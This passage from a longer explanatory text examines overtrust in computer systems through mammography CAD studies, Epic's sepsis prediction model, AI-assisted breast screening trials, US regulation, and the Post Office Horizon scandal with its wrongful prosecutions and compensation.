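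Supporters also had evidence from a good trial. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) reported a British trial that randomly assigned 31,057 women to compare one reader using CAD with two readers without it, the usual practice in Britain. The two methods found almost the same number of cancers. Yee, in *NEJM study finds single reading with mammo CAD matches double reading*, presented this as an answer to Fenton, but it was only a partial one, because American clinics normally used one reader anyway and were paying extra for CAD. Muralidhar, Haygood and colleagues (2008), in *Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer*, acknowledged the dispute but still expected the program to become more important.

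Lehman and colleagues answered most of the objections to Fenton's study. They used only digital mammograms, 625,625 in all, read by 271 radiologists between 2003 and 2009. The women had 3,159 cancers. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the program did not change the results.

| Measure | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers that radiologists found | 85.3% | 87.3% |
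| Share of healthy women whom they cleared | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 examinations | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Share of cancers found by the 107 radiologists who worked both ways | 83.3% | 89.6% |

The first three rows show no benefit. The last row suggests harm, but Lehman and colleagues advised caution because it covers only one subgroup and radiologists may have used CAD on the harder cases. Lehman and colleagues also found that radiologists using CAD detected slightly more cancers confined to the milk ducts, some of which would never have become life-threatening.

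The extra false alarms in Fenton's study had disappeared by the time of Lehman's. One explanation is that radiologists had learned to mostly ignore the marks. If so, they had corrected their own excessive trust, but insurers were still paying $400 million a year for the marks.

### Cancers the program had not marked

A radiologist who ignores false marks can still be reassured when there is no mark. Eugenio Alberdi, Andrey Povyakalo and their colleagues at City University in London reported a study of this kind of omission error in 2004, using mammograms that included many cancers the program had failed to mark. Readers who had the program's output recognised fewer than a quarter of these cancers, while a separate group without it recognised nearly half. The two groups may have differed in skill, but the gap is large.

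In 2013 Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues reanalyzed a British study in which 50 readers had each judged 180 women's mammograms with and without computer-aided detection (CAD). The original analysis had found no significant effect on average. When the team split the readers by ability and the cancers by difficulty, they found that CAD had raised the 44 less able readers' detection of 45 fairly easy cancers by 1.6 percentage points, but had lowered the six best readers' detection of the 15 hardest cancers by 14.5 points.

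Six readers are very few, and the researchers chose where to divide the groups after seeing the data, so the exact figures may be unreliable. But the pattern is plausible. The program marked mostly the easy cancers, which the best readers would have found anyway, so its marks could help them little. These readers also had the most to lose if they took the absence of a mark as reassurance. Lehman and colleagues cite a large American study with a similar result, in which radiologists were less likely to act on a visible lesion without calcium specks if CAD had left it unmarked.

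The instruction to read first without the program should have prevented this. But nobody can check how carefully a radiologist looks the first time, and one who knows the program will help may look less carefully.

### Why no single patient could reveal the error

Suppose a woman learns that she has cancer eight months after an all-clear, and her old mammogram shows a faint patch that CAD did not mark. Her records cannot show whether her radiologist missed the patch because of relying on the program or would have missed it anyway. Radiologists working without CAD missed about one cancer in eight.

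A radiologist could not have learned it from her own results either. Suppose she reads 2,000 screening mammograms a year. At the rate in Lehman's study, about ten of the women have cancer. If she finds 89.6 per cent of cancers without CAD and 83.3 per cent with it, she misses about 1.0 a year without the program and 1.7 with it. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance, she needs this many cancers read each way:

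$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2} \approx 460$$

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two detection rates. At ten cancers a year, she would have to work for about 46 years with the program and another 46 without it. Even Lehman's study was too small to confirm the smaller gap in the first row of the table, a fall from 87.3 to 85.3 per cent. By the same formula, that would take about 4,600 cancers in each group, and the study had 3,159 altogether.

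Fenton called on Congress to withdraw Medicare's coverage of CAD in a commentary published with Lehman's results and adapted in The Hospitalist as *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD*. At the start of 2017, almost ten years after Fenton's first study, Medicare stopped paying separately for CAD and included it in the fee for the mammogram, so a clinic no longer earned more by using it.

### The Epic sepsis model

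Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the body's organs. It kills more than 350,000 people a year in the United States, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. In 2018 Epic Systems released a program to predict it. More than half of American hospitals and health systems use Epic's medical-records software. Every 15 minutes the program calculated a risk score from the data in a patient's record, and it alerted the staff if the score passed a threshold the hospital had chosen.

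Epic had built its sepsis model from 405,000 patient encounters, and 170 customers representing hundreds of hospitals were using it by 2021. STAT (2022) pointed out that neither the FDA nor any independent tester had examined it before its release.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals, including 2,552 in which the patient developed sepsis. The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. Random guessing would give 0.5. Epic's own documents reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63.

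At the threshold Michigan used, the program raised alerts in 18 per cent of all stays but missed 67 per cent of the sepsis cases. Only 12 per cent of the patients with an alert had sepsis. The program flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, the patients it could have helped. News reports gave this as 7 per cent, their share of all sepsis cases. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model*, 60 per cent of the patients the program missed received timely antibiotics anyway, which leaves about 680 who did not. So the program flagged roughly one in five of the patients whom doctors treated late. That is better than 7 per cent, but staff had to deal with alerts in about 38 hospital stays for each late-treated patient it flagged.

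### How Epic got better figures

Karandeep Singh, who led the Michigan research, said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic and the researchers had defined sepsis differently. Epic had not miscalculated, but it had identified cases from hospital bills and dated the start of sepsis from the moment a doctor intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The program therefore learned to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis. It also used antibiotics as an input, so a score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection.

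The same university reported a stricter test in *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). Using only data from before a patient had received any treatment or tests for sepsis, the program did no better than chance. Brian Cantwell Smith's argument about the moon and the Thule radar also applies here, because the program may have met its specification well even though the specification described the wrong thing.

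Epic responded to the 2021 study in a statement reported in Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. It argued that the researchers had not tuned the program to their hospital and had used a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to flag more patients. It also denied that the model was secret, saying that customers could see the formula.

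The point about the threshold is weak. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms but raised the share of missed cases above 67 per cent, and the AUC does not depend on the threshold. The point about tuning is better, because Michigan is one institution and the program's accuracy varied a great deal. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives an AUC range of 0.47 to 0.83 for outside tests. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals in which the program did worse where sepsis was more common and more patients had cancer or several other conditions, which are the hospitals that most need a warning.

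Epic replaced the model in 2022. The company told Becker's Hospital Review, in *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, that it had begun work on the new version in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared, and that customers received it in August 2022. The new version uses an international definition of sepsis, and hospitals can train it on their own patients' data.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one, and it still did well when they counted only scores from before doctors had begun to act. But staff would still have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis in the next 12 hours. The researchers did not measure whether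 the program saved lives. They also warned that alerts may have prompted doctors to order the tests and antibiotics by which the study identified sepsis, which would make the program look more accurate than it is.

By August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 health care organisations were still using the old one.

### Errors in one event and errors in thousands

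When a Patriot battery let a missile through, or Fritz Hager made the Therac-25 repeat its overdose, one event was enough to show that something was wrong. Neither CAD nor the sepsis model produced such an event. Doctors missed some cancers and gave some patients antibiotics late before either program existed, so a small change in the number of these cases looks like bad luck to the people involved.

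The sepsis model made both visible and hidden errors. Nurses could recognize a false alarm when they went to a patient and found no sepsis. They complained early in the COVID-19 pandemic, and *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared their reports with the number of alerts. STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory* reports that doctors ignored the alerts or hospitals turned them off. Missed cases triggered no alert, so staff had nothing to complain about, and counting these cases required an audit of every hospital stay.

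Users of the sepsis model therefore did not especially trust it, and some who ignored every alert must have ignored correct ones. The excessive trust came mostly from organisations that installed the program without testing it on their own patients. Insurers who paid for computer-aided detection (CAD) on mammograms made a similar mistake.

| Stage | CAD for mammograms | Epic sepsis model |
|---|---|---|
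| First error | Soon after approval in 1998 | 2018 or soon after |
| First credible warning | 2004 in the laboratory, April 2007 in clinics | June 2021 |
| Recognition | No single date | Epic presented the new version as an improvement and did not say the old one had failed |
| Repair | Separate Medicare payment ended in January 2017 | New version in August 2022, with many customers still on the old one in 2025 |
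| Redress | None known | None known |

Researchers could estimate how many cancers might have been missed because of CAD, but nobody can say which women had them, so no one can claim redress. McCarthy expected reality to correct overconfidence rudely, but in both cases the correction came in medical journals, and users who had not read them could go on as before.

### Artificial intelligence in breast screening today

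The older CAD programs looked for features that their designers had described. Newer programs learn from hundreds of thousands of past mammograms and are supported by much better evidence.

The largest completed randomised trial, MASAI, assigned 105,934 Swedish women to ordinary screening by two radiologists or to screening with an AI program. The program scored each mammogram for risk. Two radiologists read the mammograms with the highest scores and one read the rest, which cut the number of readings by 44 per cent. The Telegraph India's *AI-supported mammography more effective than standard screening* reports that radiologists found 338 cancers at screening in the AI group and 262 in the other. The rate of false alarms was nearly the same in both groups.

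The final results, published in January 2026, concern interval cancers, which screening missed or which grew quickly afterwards. According to HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026), there were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Newspapers reported this as a 12 per cent reduction, but the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from a 35 per cent reduction to an 18 per cent increase. The trial showed that AI with fewer readings is about as safe as two radiologists, but not that it is safer.

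Sensitivity also rose, from 73.8 to 80.5 per cent, but this overstates the benefit. Over the two years doctors found 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the other, although the women had been assigned at random and the true numbers should have been similar. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Without AI, most of the extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening or not at all. Finding them early may help a great deal in the cases that a later screening would have found.

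Even so, MASAI measured what happened to women in a working screening programme, which nobody had done for CAD before clinics bought it. Its results may not carry over to other countries. American clinics normally use one reader, so they have no second reading to save. Kalyan Sivasailam, who runs an Indian radiology company, warned that Sweden has uniform equipment and experienced radiologists, while image quality in India varies widely between hospitals. De Dombal's program had the same problem when it moved from Leeds to Copenhagen.

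AI has also been used to choose women for a further test. In a trial described in Hall's *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (2026), a program picked out women at high risk among those whose mammograms had looked normal. Failures to detect cancer early were less than a fifth as common among those who then had an MRI scan. In November 2026 England launched a larger trial of AI-assisted screening. It will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years and cost £10 million, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). Recruitment had begun by early December, according to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world's largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

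### American rules on testing and disclosure

Programs that analyse medical images count as medical devices in the United States, so their makers need the FDA's permission to sell them. Since 2020, the maker of a new program for marking mammograms has been able to get permission by showing that the program is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The Therac-25's maker used the same route. The maker of a mammogram program must also supply test results, but the FDA does not generally require a randomised trial like MASAI.

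The rules for programs that work from patients' records are looser. A 2016 law exempts some of them from FDA regulation if, among other conditions, a doctor can independently review the basis for the program's recommendation and does not have to rely mainly on the program. This is close to what Buchanan asked for in 1976. But Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025) point out that if a program weighs more factors than a doctor has time to assess, it is in practice making the decision, however its maker describes it.

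In guidance issued in September 2022, the FDA took the view that programs warning of urgent conditions such as sepsis are devices and do not qualify for the exemption. It revised the guidance in January 2026 to give makers more freedom to offer a single recommendation, but urgent warnings still generally do not qualify. Bayesian Health, which grew out of research at Johns Hopkins University, obtained FDA clearance for its sepsis program in 2026.

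Since January 2025, a separate rule has required companies that sell federally certified medical-records software to tell customers how they developed and tested any predictive model they supply, including whether anyone outside the company had checked it. Companies can still sell a model that no outsider has tested. In December 2025 the health department proposed dropping the disclosure requirement as part of a wider effort to cut regulation.

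That leaves much of the checking to hospitals. Habib, Lin and Grant (2021), in *The Epic Sepsis Model Falls Short*, the editorial published with the Michigan study, argued for outside validation before hospitals adopt such programs widely. Local training makes this harder, because each hospital then has its own version, and a good result in Cleveland is weak evidence that the version in Atlanta works. The American Council on Science and Health's *Unregulated Algorithms in Healthcare* said that adapting Epic's model to each hospital might improve it, and asked, "but who will be the judge?" In a national survey that Paige Nong and colleagues published in 2025, 61 per cent of the hospitals that used predictive models had tested the models' accuracy on their own patients.

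## The Post Office Horizon system, 1999 to 2026

From 1999, an accounting program called Horizon showed shortfalls at British post offices where no money was missing. Many of the people who ran those branches said so at once. They knew whether they had taken money, whereas a patient whose radiologist missed a cancer can't tell whether a computer was to blame. The government-owned Post Office demanded the money anyway and went on prosecuting people until 2015.

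### How a false shortfall arose

Most British post offices are small branches, often inside a shop, which a self-employed sub-postmaster runs under contract. The cash and stamps belong to the Post Office. ICL, a British computer company that Fujitsu owned and later absorbed, built Horizon to replace the branches' paper accounts. Staff entered each sale, pension payment and deposit at the counter, and Horizon calculated how much cash the branch should hold:

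$$\text{expected cash} = \text{opening cash} + \text{cash received} - \text{cash paid out}$$

At the end of each week, or each month from 2005, the sub-postmaster counted the cash. If the count came to less than the expected figure, the difference was a shortfall. Theft could cause a shortfall, and so could handing a customer two £20 notes that had stuck together. A software fault could also cause one by recording cash that had never arrived. The expected figure then rose while the cash in the safe stayed the same, and the resulting shortfall looked like any other on the screen.

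The High Court judge Peter Fraser worked through 29 alleged bugs in an appendix to his judgment of December 2019. One takes its name from Dalmellington, the Scottish branch where it came to light in October 2015:

1. The sub-postmistress took £8,000 in cash from her main branch to a small outreach branch that she also ran.
2. She scanned the barcode on the cash pouch and confirmed the delivery. Horizon added £8,000 to the outreach branch's expected cash.
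3. The screen should then have closed, but it stayed open as if the delivery were still waiting for confirmation. She pressed Enter again.
4. Each further press recorded the same pouch as a new delivery. Horizon ended up with four deliveries, or £32,000.

She had £8,000, so the program showed a shortfall of £24,000.

Fujitsu searched its records and found 112 duplicate deliveries at 88 branches since 2010. In 108 cases someone had corrected the account at the time, which was possible because a separate record showed how much cash had been in the pouch. But staff had treated each duplicate as a mistake to reverse, and the bug stayed in the program for five years. For many other false shortfalls, the sub-postmaster had no second record to use as evidence.

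### Why the sub-postmaster had to pay

The older standard contract made sub-postmasters responsible for losses caused by their own "negligence, carelessness or error". For almost twenty years the Post Office acted as though this covered any shortfall that Horizon showed, and collected the money from sub-postmasters. In March 2019 Fraser ruled that under that contract the Post Office had to show that the sub-postmaster was at fault.

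A sub-postmaster could not begin a new accounting period until she had signed off the old one. If she couldn't explain a shortfall, she could pay the difference herself, accept it as a debt, or record cash she did not have and hope that the mistake would be found. The last choice exposed her to a charge of false accounting.

Jo Hamilton, who ran a branch in a Hampshire village, rang the helpline to report a shortfall of about £2,000, followed the instructions and watched the shortfall double. The Post Office later charged her with stealing £36,000, although its own investigator had found no evidence of theft. The Post Office dropped the theft charge when she pleaded guilty to false accounting. Guilty pleas like hers then looked like further proof that Horizon's figures were right.

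In England and Wales any organisation can bring a private prosecution, and the Post Office had its own investigators and criminal lawyers. It was therefore the supposed victim, the investigator and the prosecutor, and it stood to recover the alleged shortfall. If the shortfall was false, the Post Office was not owed the money the sub-postmaster paid. Independent investigators later raised the possibility that some of this money had ended up in the Post Office's profits.

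### The presumption that a computer was working

Horizon's figures carried great weight in court partly because of a change in the law. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a prosecutor who wanted to use a computer record had to show that:

- there were no reasonable grounds for believing the record inaccurate because of improper use of the computer; and
- the computer had been operating properly at the time, or any fault had not affected the record.

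In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended repealing section 69. It thought the rule was hard to satisfy for large networks, could shut out good evidence and did little to expose unreliable evidence. It also relied on a remark by the legal scholar Colin Tapper that most computer error is "either immediately detectable or results from error in the data entered". That is close to McCarthy's prediction, and Parliament in effect legislated on that assumption when it repealed section 69 in 1999. The repeal took effect in April 2000, while the Post Office was installing Horizon.

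Courts then returned to an older presumption that a machine was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary, which they had applied to speedometers and traffic lights. The presumption is mild in principle, because once a defendant produces some evidence of a fault, the prosecution has to prove that the computer was working.

That evidence was hard to get. Fujitsu's engineers kept a log of known errors and a file on each fault they investigated, but sub-postmasters could not see these records, and most did not know they existed. A defendant could ask the court to order disclosure, but the Post Office would object that she had not identified a particular fault, which she could not do without the records. Even in the litigation that ended in 2019, when it faced experienced lawyers, the Post Office resisted handing over the error log and argued that it belonged to Fujitsu.

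Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, had the same difficulty in a civil case. He rang the helpline 91 times about shortfalls in his accounts. The Post Office sued him for about £26,000, and he could not afford a lawyer. In January 2007 the judge found that Horizon had been working properly and that the losses were real. Castleton had to pay the Post Office's costs of £321,000, which bankrupted him.

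Keeping section 69 might not have helped much. In 1993 the House of Lords had accepted a store detective's word that a shop's tills were working, so the test was never demanding. Fujitsu's witnesses also kept including the section 69 wording in their statements for years after the repeal, so they would presumably have signed the same statements if the law had still required them.

### Rare faults in a large network

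The Post Office often argued that Horizon processed millions of transactions correctly for thousands of branches. This was true, but it was poor evidence about any particular shortfall. Suppose there are 12,000 branches, each producing an account every month, and the software creates a serious false shortfall in one account in 10,000. Suppose also that theft or carelessness causes an equally large real one in two accounts in 10,000. If a branch has a serious shortfall, the chance that the software caused it is

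$$\frac{1/10{,}000}{1/10{,}000 + 2/10{,}000} = \frac{1}{3}.$$

In this example, 99.99 per cent of accounts are free of false shortfalls, yet a third of the people the Post Office pursues, about 14 a year scattered across the country, have no real shortfall. This is because the 99.99 per cent covers all accounts, while the Post Office took people to court only over accounts that showed money missing.

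The Post Office's expert witness in the 2019 trial made a more elaborate version of this argument, estimating that bugs were far too rare to explain more than a tiny part of the claimants' losses. Fraser rejected the calculation because of its assumptions.

### Warnings, 1998 to 2010

| Stage | Date |
|---|---|
| First error | During the first installations, 1999 to 2000 |
| First credible warning | Early 2004, from an independent expert |
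| Recognition | July 2013 in confidential legal advice; December 2019 in public |
| Repair | Prosecutions dwindled after 2013 and stopped in 2015; a much more reliable version of the software from 2017 |
| Redress | First convictions quashed in December 2020; compensation still incomplete in late 2026 |
| General safeguard | None by April 2025, when the government finished taking evidence on the presumption |

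In 1998, before any branch used Horizon, an internal task force at ICL reported that the part of the system that kept the branch accounts was badly written. One routine only had to reverse the sign of a number. For positive numbers, it did this by subtracting twice the number from the number itself. The answer was right, but the task force doubted that whoever wrote the routine understood elementary mathematics. The task force wanted this part of Horizon rewritten, but ICL's managers decided to keep patching it.

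Alan Bates, who ran a branch in Llandudno, started reporting unexplained shortfalls in 2000. He refused to accept liability for figures he could not check, and in 2003 the Post Office ended his contract.

The Post Office received its first independent warning the next year. In a civil case about a branch at Cleveleys, Lancashire, Jason Coyne, a computer expert acting for both sides, reviewed about 90 calls the sub-postmistress had made to the helpline. He concluded that 63 were undoubtedly about system failures and that the technology in her branch was "clearly defective". The Post Office settled the case, reportedly for £187,000, and continued to prosecute sub-postmasters. Coyne had seen the records for only one branch, so he could not establish how common the faults were, but his findings gave the Post Office a specific reason to look at other branches.

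In May 2009 the trade magazine Computer Weekly published the stories of seven sub-postmasters. Its article *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council* reports that they formed an action group that September. Until then many had believed they were alone, because helpline staff told callers that nobody else was having trouble. The Therac-25's maker had told hospitals much the same, but hospital physicists had a users' group and published journals, while sub-postmasters suspected of theft had strong reason to keep quiet.

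The Post Office responded to the publicity with an internal report in August 2010. Its author, Rod Ismay, who was in charge of branch accounting, later told the inquiry that managers had asked him only for reasons to have confidence in Horizon. He advised against an independent review, arguing that any sign that the Post Office doubted its own system "would mean that all criminal prosecutions would have to be stayed".

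### The trial of Seema Misra

That autumn Fujitsu and Post Office staff met to discuss a new bug that had affected about 60 branches. When a sub-postmaster closed an accounting period with a discrepancy, Horizon gave her the option of moving it to a temporary account. If she pressed cancel at one point and then carried on, the discrepancy disappeared from her screen but remained in the Post Office's central records, so her branch appeared to balance when it might not.

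According to the note of the meeting, the staff worried that news of the bug could damage confidence in Horizon, affect court cases and give branches "ammunition to blame Horizon". They also considered having Fujitsu alter the branches' accounts to bring the discrepancy back, but noted that this could raise questions about tampering and might have "moral implications" if nobody told the branches.

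A Post Office employee sent the note to the organisation's criminal lawyers on 8 October 2010. Three days later, the Post Office put Seema Misra on trial for stealing about £74,000 from her branch in West Byfleet, Surrey. Her defence was that Horizon was unreliable, and her lawyers had asked repeatedly for its records. The Post Office did not show them the note. The jury convicted her, and she went to prison while pregnant. Afterwards, a Post Office lawyer wrote to colleagues that he hoped the case would discourage others from joining the "Horizon bashing bandwagon".

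The bug in the note probably did not cause Misra's shortfall, which had built up earlier, on the old version of Horizon. But the note would have given the jury evidence that Horizon could produce wrong accounts without the sub-postmaster knowing, which Misra needed to rebut the presumption.

### The investigators and the barrister, 2012 to 2015

Under pressure from members of Parliament, the Post Office hired Second Sight, a small firm of forensic accountants, in 2012. In July 2013 the firm reported that it had so far found no evidence of system-wide problems with the software, but it also described two bugs that had affected 76 branches. In public, the Post Office emphasized the absence of system-wide problems.

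The Post Office's lawyers were more worried about the bugs. Gareth Jenkins, a Fujitsu engineer and the main technical witness in its prosecutions, had known of bugs that he had not mentioned in court. On 15 July Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office, wrote that Jenkins had broken his duty as an expert witness and that the Post Office could not use him again. The Post Office had lawyers review past convictions, but it did not give Clarke's advice to the people it had convicted. Their lawyers first saw it in November 2020.

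Clarke's advice best marks when the Post Office privately recognised the problem. Until then, someone at the top could perhaps have believed that nothing was seriously wrong with the prosecutions, but now the organisation had written advice from its own side that its key witness had kept relevant facts from the courts.

The Post Office also set up a mediation scheme, to which about 150 sub-postmasters applied. Second Sight examined their cases, became more critical and asked for files that the Post Office was reluctant to release. In 2015 the Post Office dismissed the firm and ended the scheme. That year Jane MacLeod, by then the Post Office's general counsel, sent Computer Weekly a threatening letter while the magazine was looking into the affair.

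### *Bates v Post Office*

Bates and 554 others then sued. According to Computer Weekly, the Post Office spent more than £100 million of public money on the case. After losing the first judgment in March 2019, it asked Fraser to step down, alleging bias, but both he and the Court of Appeal refused.

The second trial was about the software. Coyne, now the claimants' expert, finally had the error logs and fault files, so the two sides could argue about individual bugs rather than general impressions of reliability. Fraser found that the original version of Horizon was not remotely robust and that the version introduced in 2010 still had many faults. He called the Post Office's insistence that Horizon was reliable "the 21st century equivalent of maintaining that the earth is flat". He also found that Fujitsu's staff could insert transactions into a branch's accounts without the sub-postmaster's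 knowledge, which the Post Office had long denied.

Five days before that judgment came out, the Post Office agreed to settle for almost £58 million and admitted it had got things wrong. Most of the money went on the claimants' legal and funding costs. That left about £12 million, or a little over £20,000 for each claimant. Many had paid the Post Office more than that for losses that never happened.

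The settlement left the convictions in place. A Crown Court overturned the convictions of six people in December 2020, and the Court of Appeal quashed those of another 39 in April 2021. The Post Office had conceded that most of these people had not had a fair trial, but in most of the cases it denied that prosecuting them at all had been an abuse. The judges disagreed and called the prosecutions an "affront to the conscience of the court", as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Post Office dishonesty in Horizon scandal is reason enough*. They upheld three convictions because the evidence in those cases did not depend on Horizon.

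### Clearing everyone at once

Appeals were slow because each convicted person had to bring their own, and many wanted nothing more to do with courts. By early 2024 the courts had cleared only about a hundred people. That January ITV broadcast a drama about Bates that more than 10 million people watched in its first week. Four and a half months later Parliament passed the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act, which quashed the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland that met its conditions. Scotland passed its own Act in June.

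Parliament had never overturned so many convictions itself, and some lawyers thought that letting politicians overrule courts set a dangerous precedent. The government accepted that the Act would clear some people who really had stolen. It argued that reviewing each case separately would take years and leave innocent people waiting, and that many of the files no longer existed. Anyone claiming compensation for a conviction quashed this way must sign a statement that they did not commit the crime.

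The Act left out about 100 people whom the Department for Work and Pensions had prosecuted, with the Post Office's support, in benefit fraud cases. In July 2026 the department's review of those cases was still running late, according to Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026).

| Measure | Number | As of |
|---|---|---|
| People the Post Office itself prosecuted on Horizon evidence, 2000 to 2015 | 736 | April 2021 |
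| People convicted in the UK, whoever prosecuted them | About 1,000 | July 2025 |
| People prosecuted but not convicted | 50 to 60 | July 2025 |
| People sent to prison | About 236 | July 2025 |
| Convicted people who had accepted a first interim payment from the scheme now running | 540 | 31 July 2026 |
| People compensated under all the Horizon schemes | Over 14,000 | 30 September 2026 |
| Total compensation | £1,731 million | 30 September 2026 |

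The figure of 1,000 comes from Sir Wyn Williams, the retired judge who chairs the public inquiry. It is higher than 736 because state prosecutors also brought cases. Thousands more lost their contracts or paid false shortfalls without going to court. The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers* reports that 59 people told the inquiry they had contemplated suicide because of Horizon or the Post Office. Williams thought there was "a real possibility" that Horizon had contributed to 13 suicides.

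### Compensation

People with convictions can take £600,000 to settle their claims in full, and most others can take £75,000. Either group can ask for an individual assessment instead. Williams criticised the Post Office and its advisers for an "unnecessarily adversarial attitude" to the claims, and wrote that "unjustifiable delays" had plagued them.

Payments have since sped up. According to *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 July 2026* (2026), the total paid rose from £1,176 million in August 2025 to £1,666 million eleven months later. But 63 of the 555 people who won in 2019 had still not settled.

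The largest scheme is for people who paid shortfalls but were never convicted. It had received 2,417 eligible claims by March 2021 and has received 12,192 since. About five in six claims therefore came from people who had missed the original round, even though it took place more than ten years after the first press reports. Some had probably believed until the drama that they had made the mistakes themselves. A 2020 count of Horizon's victims based on lawsuits and complaints would have missed most of them. Post Office's *Horizon Shortfall Scheme* gives 31 January 2026 as the date the scheme closed to new applicants.

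### Who believed Horizon and who knew better

Much of what happened came from people trusting Horizon too much in good faith. Juries and most judges did not know about its faults, and they heard a Fujitsu engineer vouch for it. Branch auditors had the job of comparing the cash with the figure on the screen. Many showed something like automation bias, since they took that figure as proof and did not look for the missing money. An investigator who had asked where £74,000 had gone, and found no trace of it in the accused's bank account, would have had a reason to doubt the program.

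It is harder to judge people who knew that Horizon had bugs but thought the case in front of them was sound. Jenkins told the inquiry in 2024 that this had been his position. He said he had believed the bugs were few and confined to particular branches, and that nobody had properly explained an expert witness's duties to him. If that is true, he overtrusted the program in the cases at hand while knowing more about its faults than almost anyone. That would not excuse the silence about the bugs, because the court needed to know about them to judge for itself whether they mattered.

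Paula Vennells, the Post Office's chief executive from 2012 to 2019, told the inquiry that she had been too trusting of colleagues who assured her that the system was sound. Computer Weekly reports that the government similarly admitted the Post Office had misled it with constant reassurances. Bates put more of the blame on officials, saying in evidence described in Computer Weekly's *Post Office scandal* that he was certain civil servants and the Post Office had been "briefing ministers in the direction they wanted". Because each layer relied on the one below, a few people who withheld what they knew could leave many others sincerely believing that the system was sound.

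Williams has so far published only the part of his report on the victims and their compensation, but it includes some findings about who knew of the faults. City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system* reports his findings that Fujitsu employees knew of "bugs, errors and defects", that Post Office officials "should have known" of them, and that managers at both organisations maintained a fiction that the data was accurate. The Independent reports a stronger finding, that a number of senior Post Office people were aware that the original version could make errors. The difference matters because someone who should have known may only have been negligent. Williams has left the question of which individuals knew what to his final report.

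The Post Office no longer defends its conduct. When the first volume of the inquiry's report appeared, it apologised "unreservedly for the suffering". Fujitsu's European head, Paul Patterson, told MPs in January 2024 that the system had bugs from an early stage, that the company had helped the Post Office prosecute sub-postmasters, and that it was truly sorry. He also told the inquiry that the Post Office had known about bugs. He accepted that Fujitsu had a moral obligation to contribute to the compensation, but the company wanted to wait until the inquiry finished before settling on an amount. In June 2026 a committee of MPs urged Fujitsu to make an interim payment "immediately", according to the Morning Star's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year*.

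### The position in late 2026

The final report had not been published by the end of November. Williams had said in July that he was "some months away", and UA.News' *UK police focus on 15 suspects in Horizon case*, relaying a BBC report, puts publication in early 2027.

The police have also waited for it. Rowe reports in *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe* that detectives are concentrating on 15 suspects, 12 of whom they have interviewed, out of more than 50 people of interest. They had aimed to send files to prosecutors by late 2027 or early 2028, but said they would need 210 investigators, and they have 135. *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation*, in Computer Weekly, reports that their commander warned in the spring of a delay of up to five years without more money. The Home Office has since added £8.5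 million. Even on the original timetable, any trial would begin more than 23 years after Coyne's report. MacLeod, who lives in Australia, refused to give oral evidence to the inquiry, and the solicitors' regulator has brought a disciplinary case against her for refusing.

An earlier program, Capture, caused similar trouble at some branches in the 1990s. It was probably faulty as well, and its users are now receiving compensation. On 21 October 2026 the government announced an independent investigation into other software that branches had used before Horizon. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals* also sets closing dates for new claims of 31 March 2027 for Capture and 31 July 2027 for Horizon convictions.

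### Changing the rule on computer evidence

In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the legal presumption that computers work correctly, which had helped to convict sub-postmasters. The presumption was still the law when the call for evidence closed in April, about a year after Parliament had quashed hundreds of convictions that rested on it.

The case for keeping some presumption that computers work correctly is that prosecutors use computer records, such as text messages, breath tests and card payments, in nearly every trial. If they had to prove each time that the device had worked, trials would take longer and cost more, and defendants with no real doubt about the evidence could use the rule to obstruct the trial. The ministry therefore suggested treating simple, routine devices differently from complex software. The two are hard to separate, because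 a device as simple as a shop till may be part of a national network.

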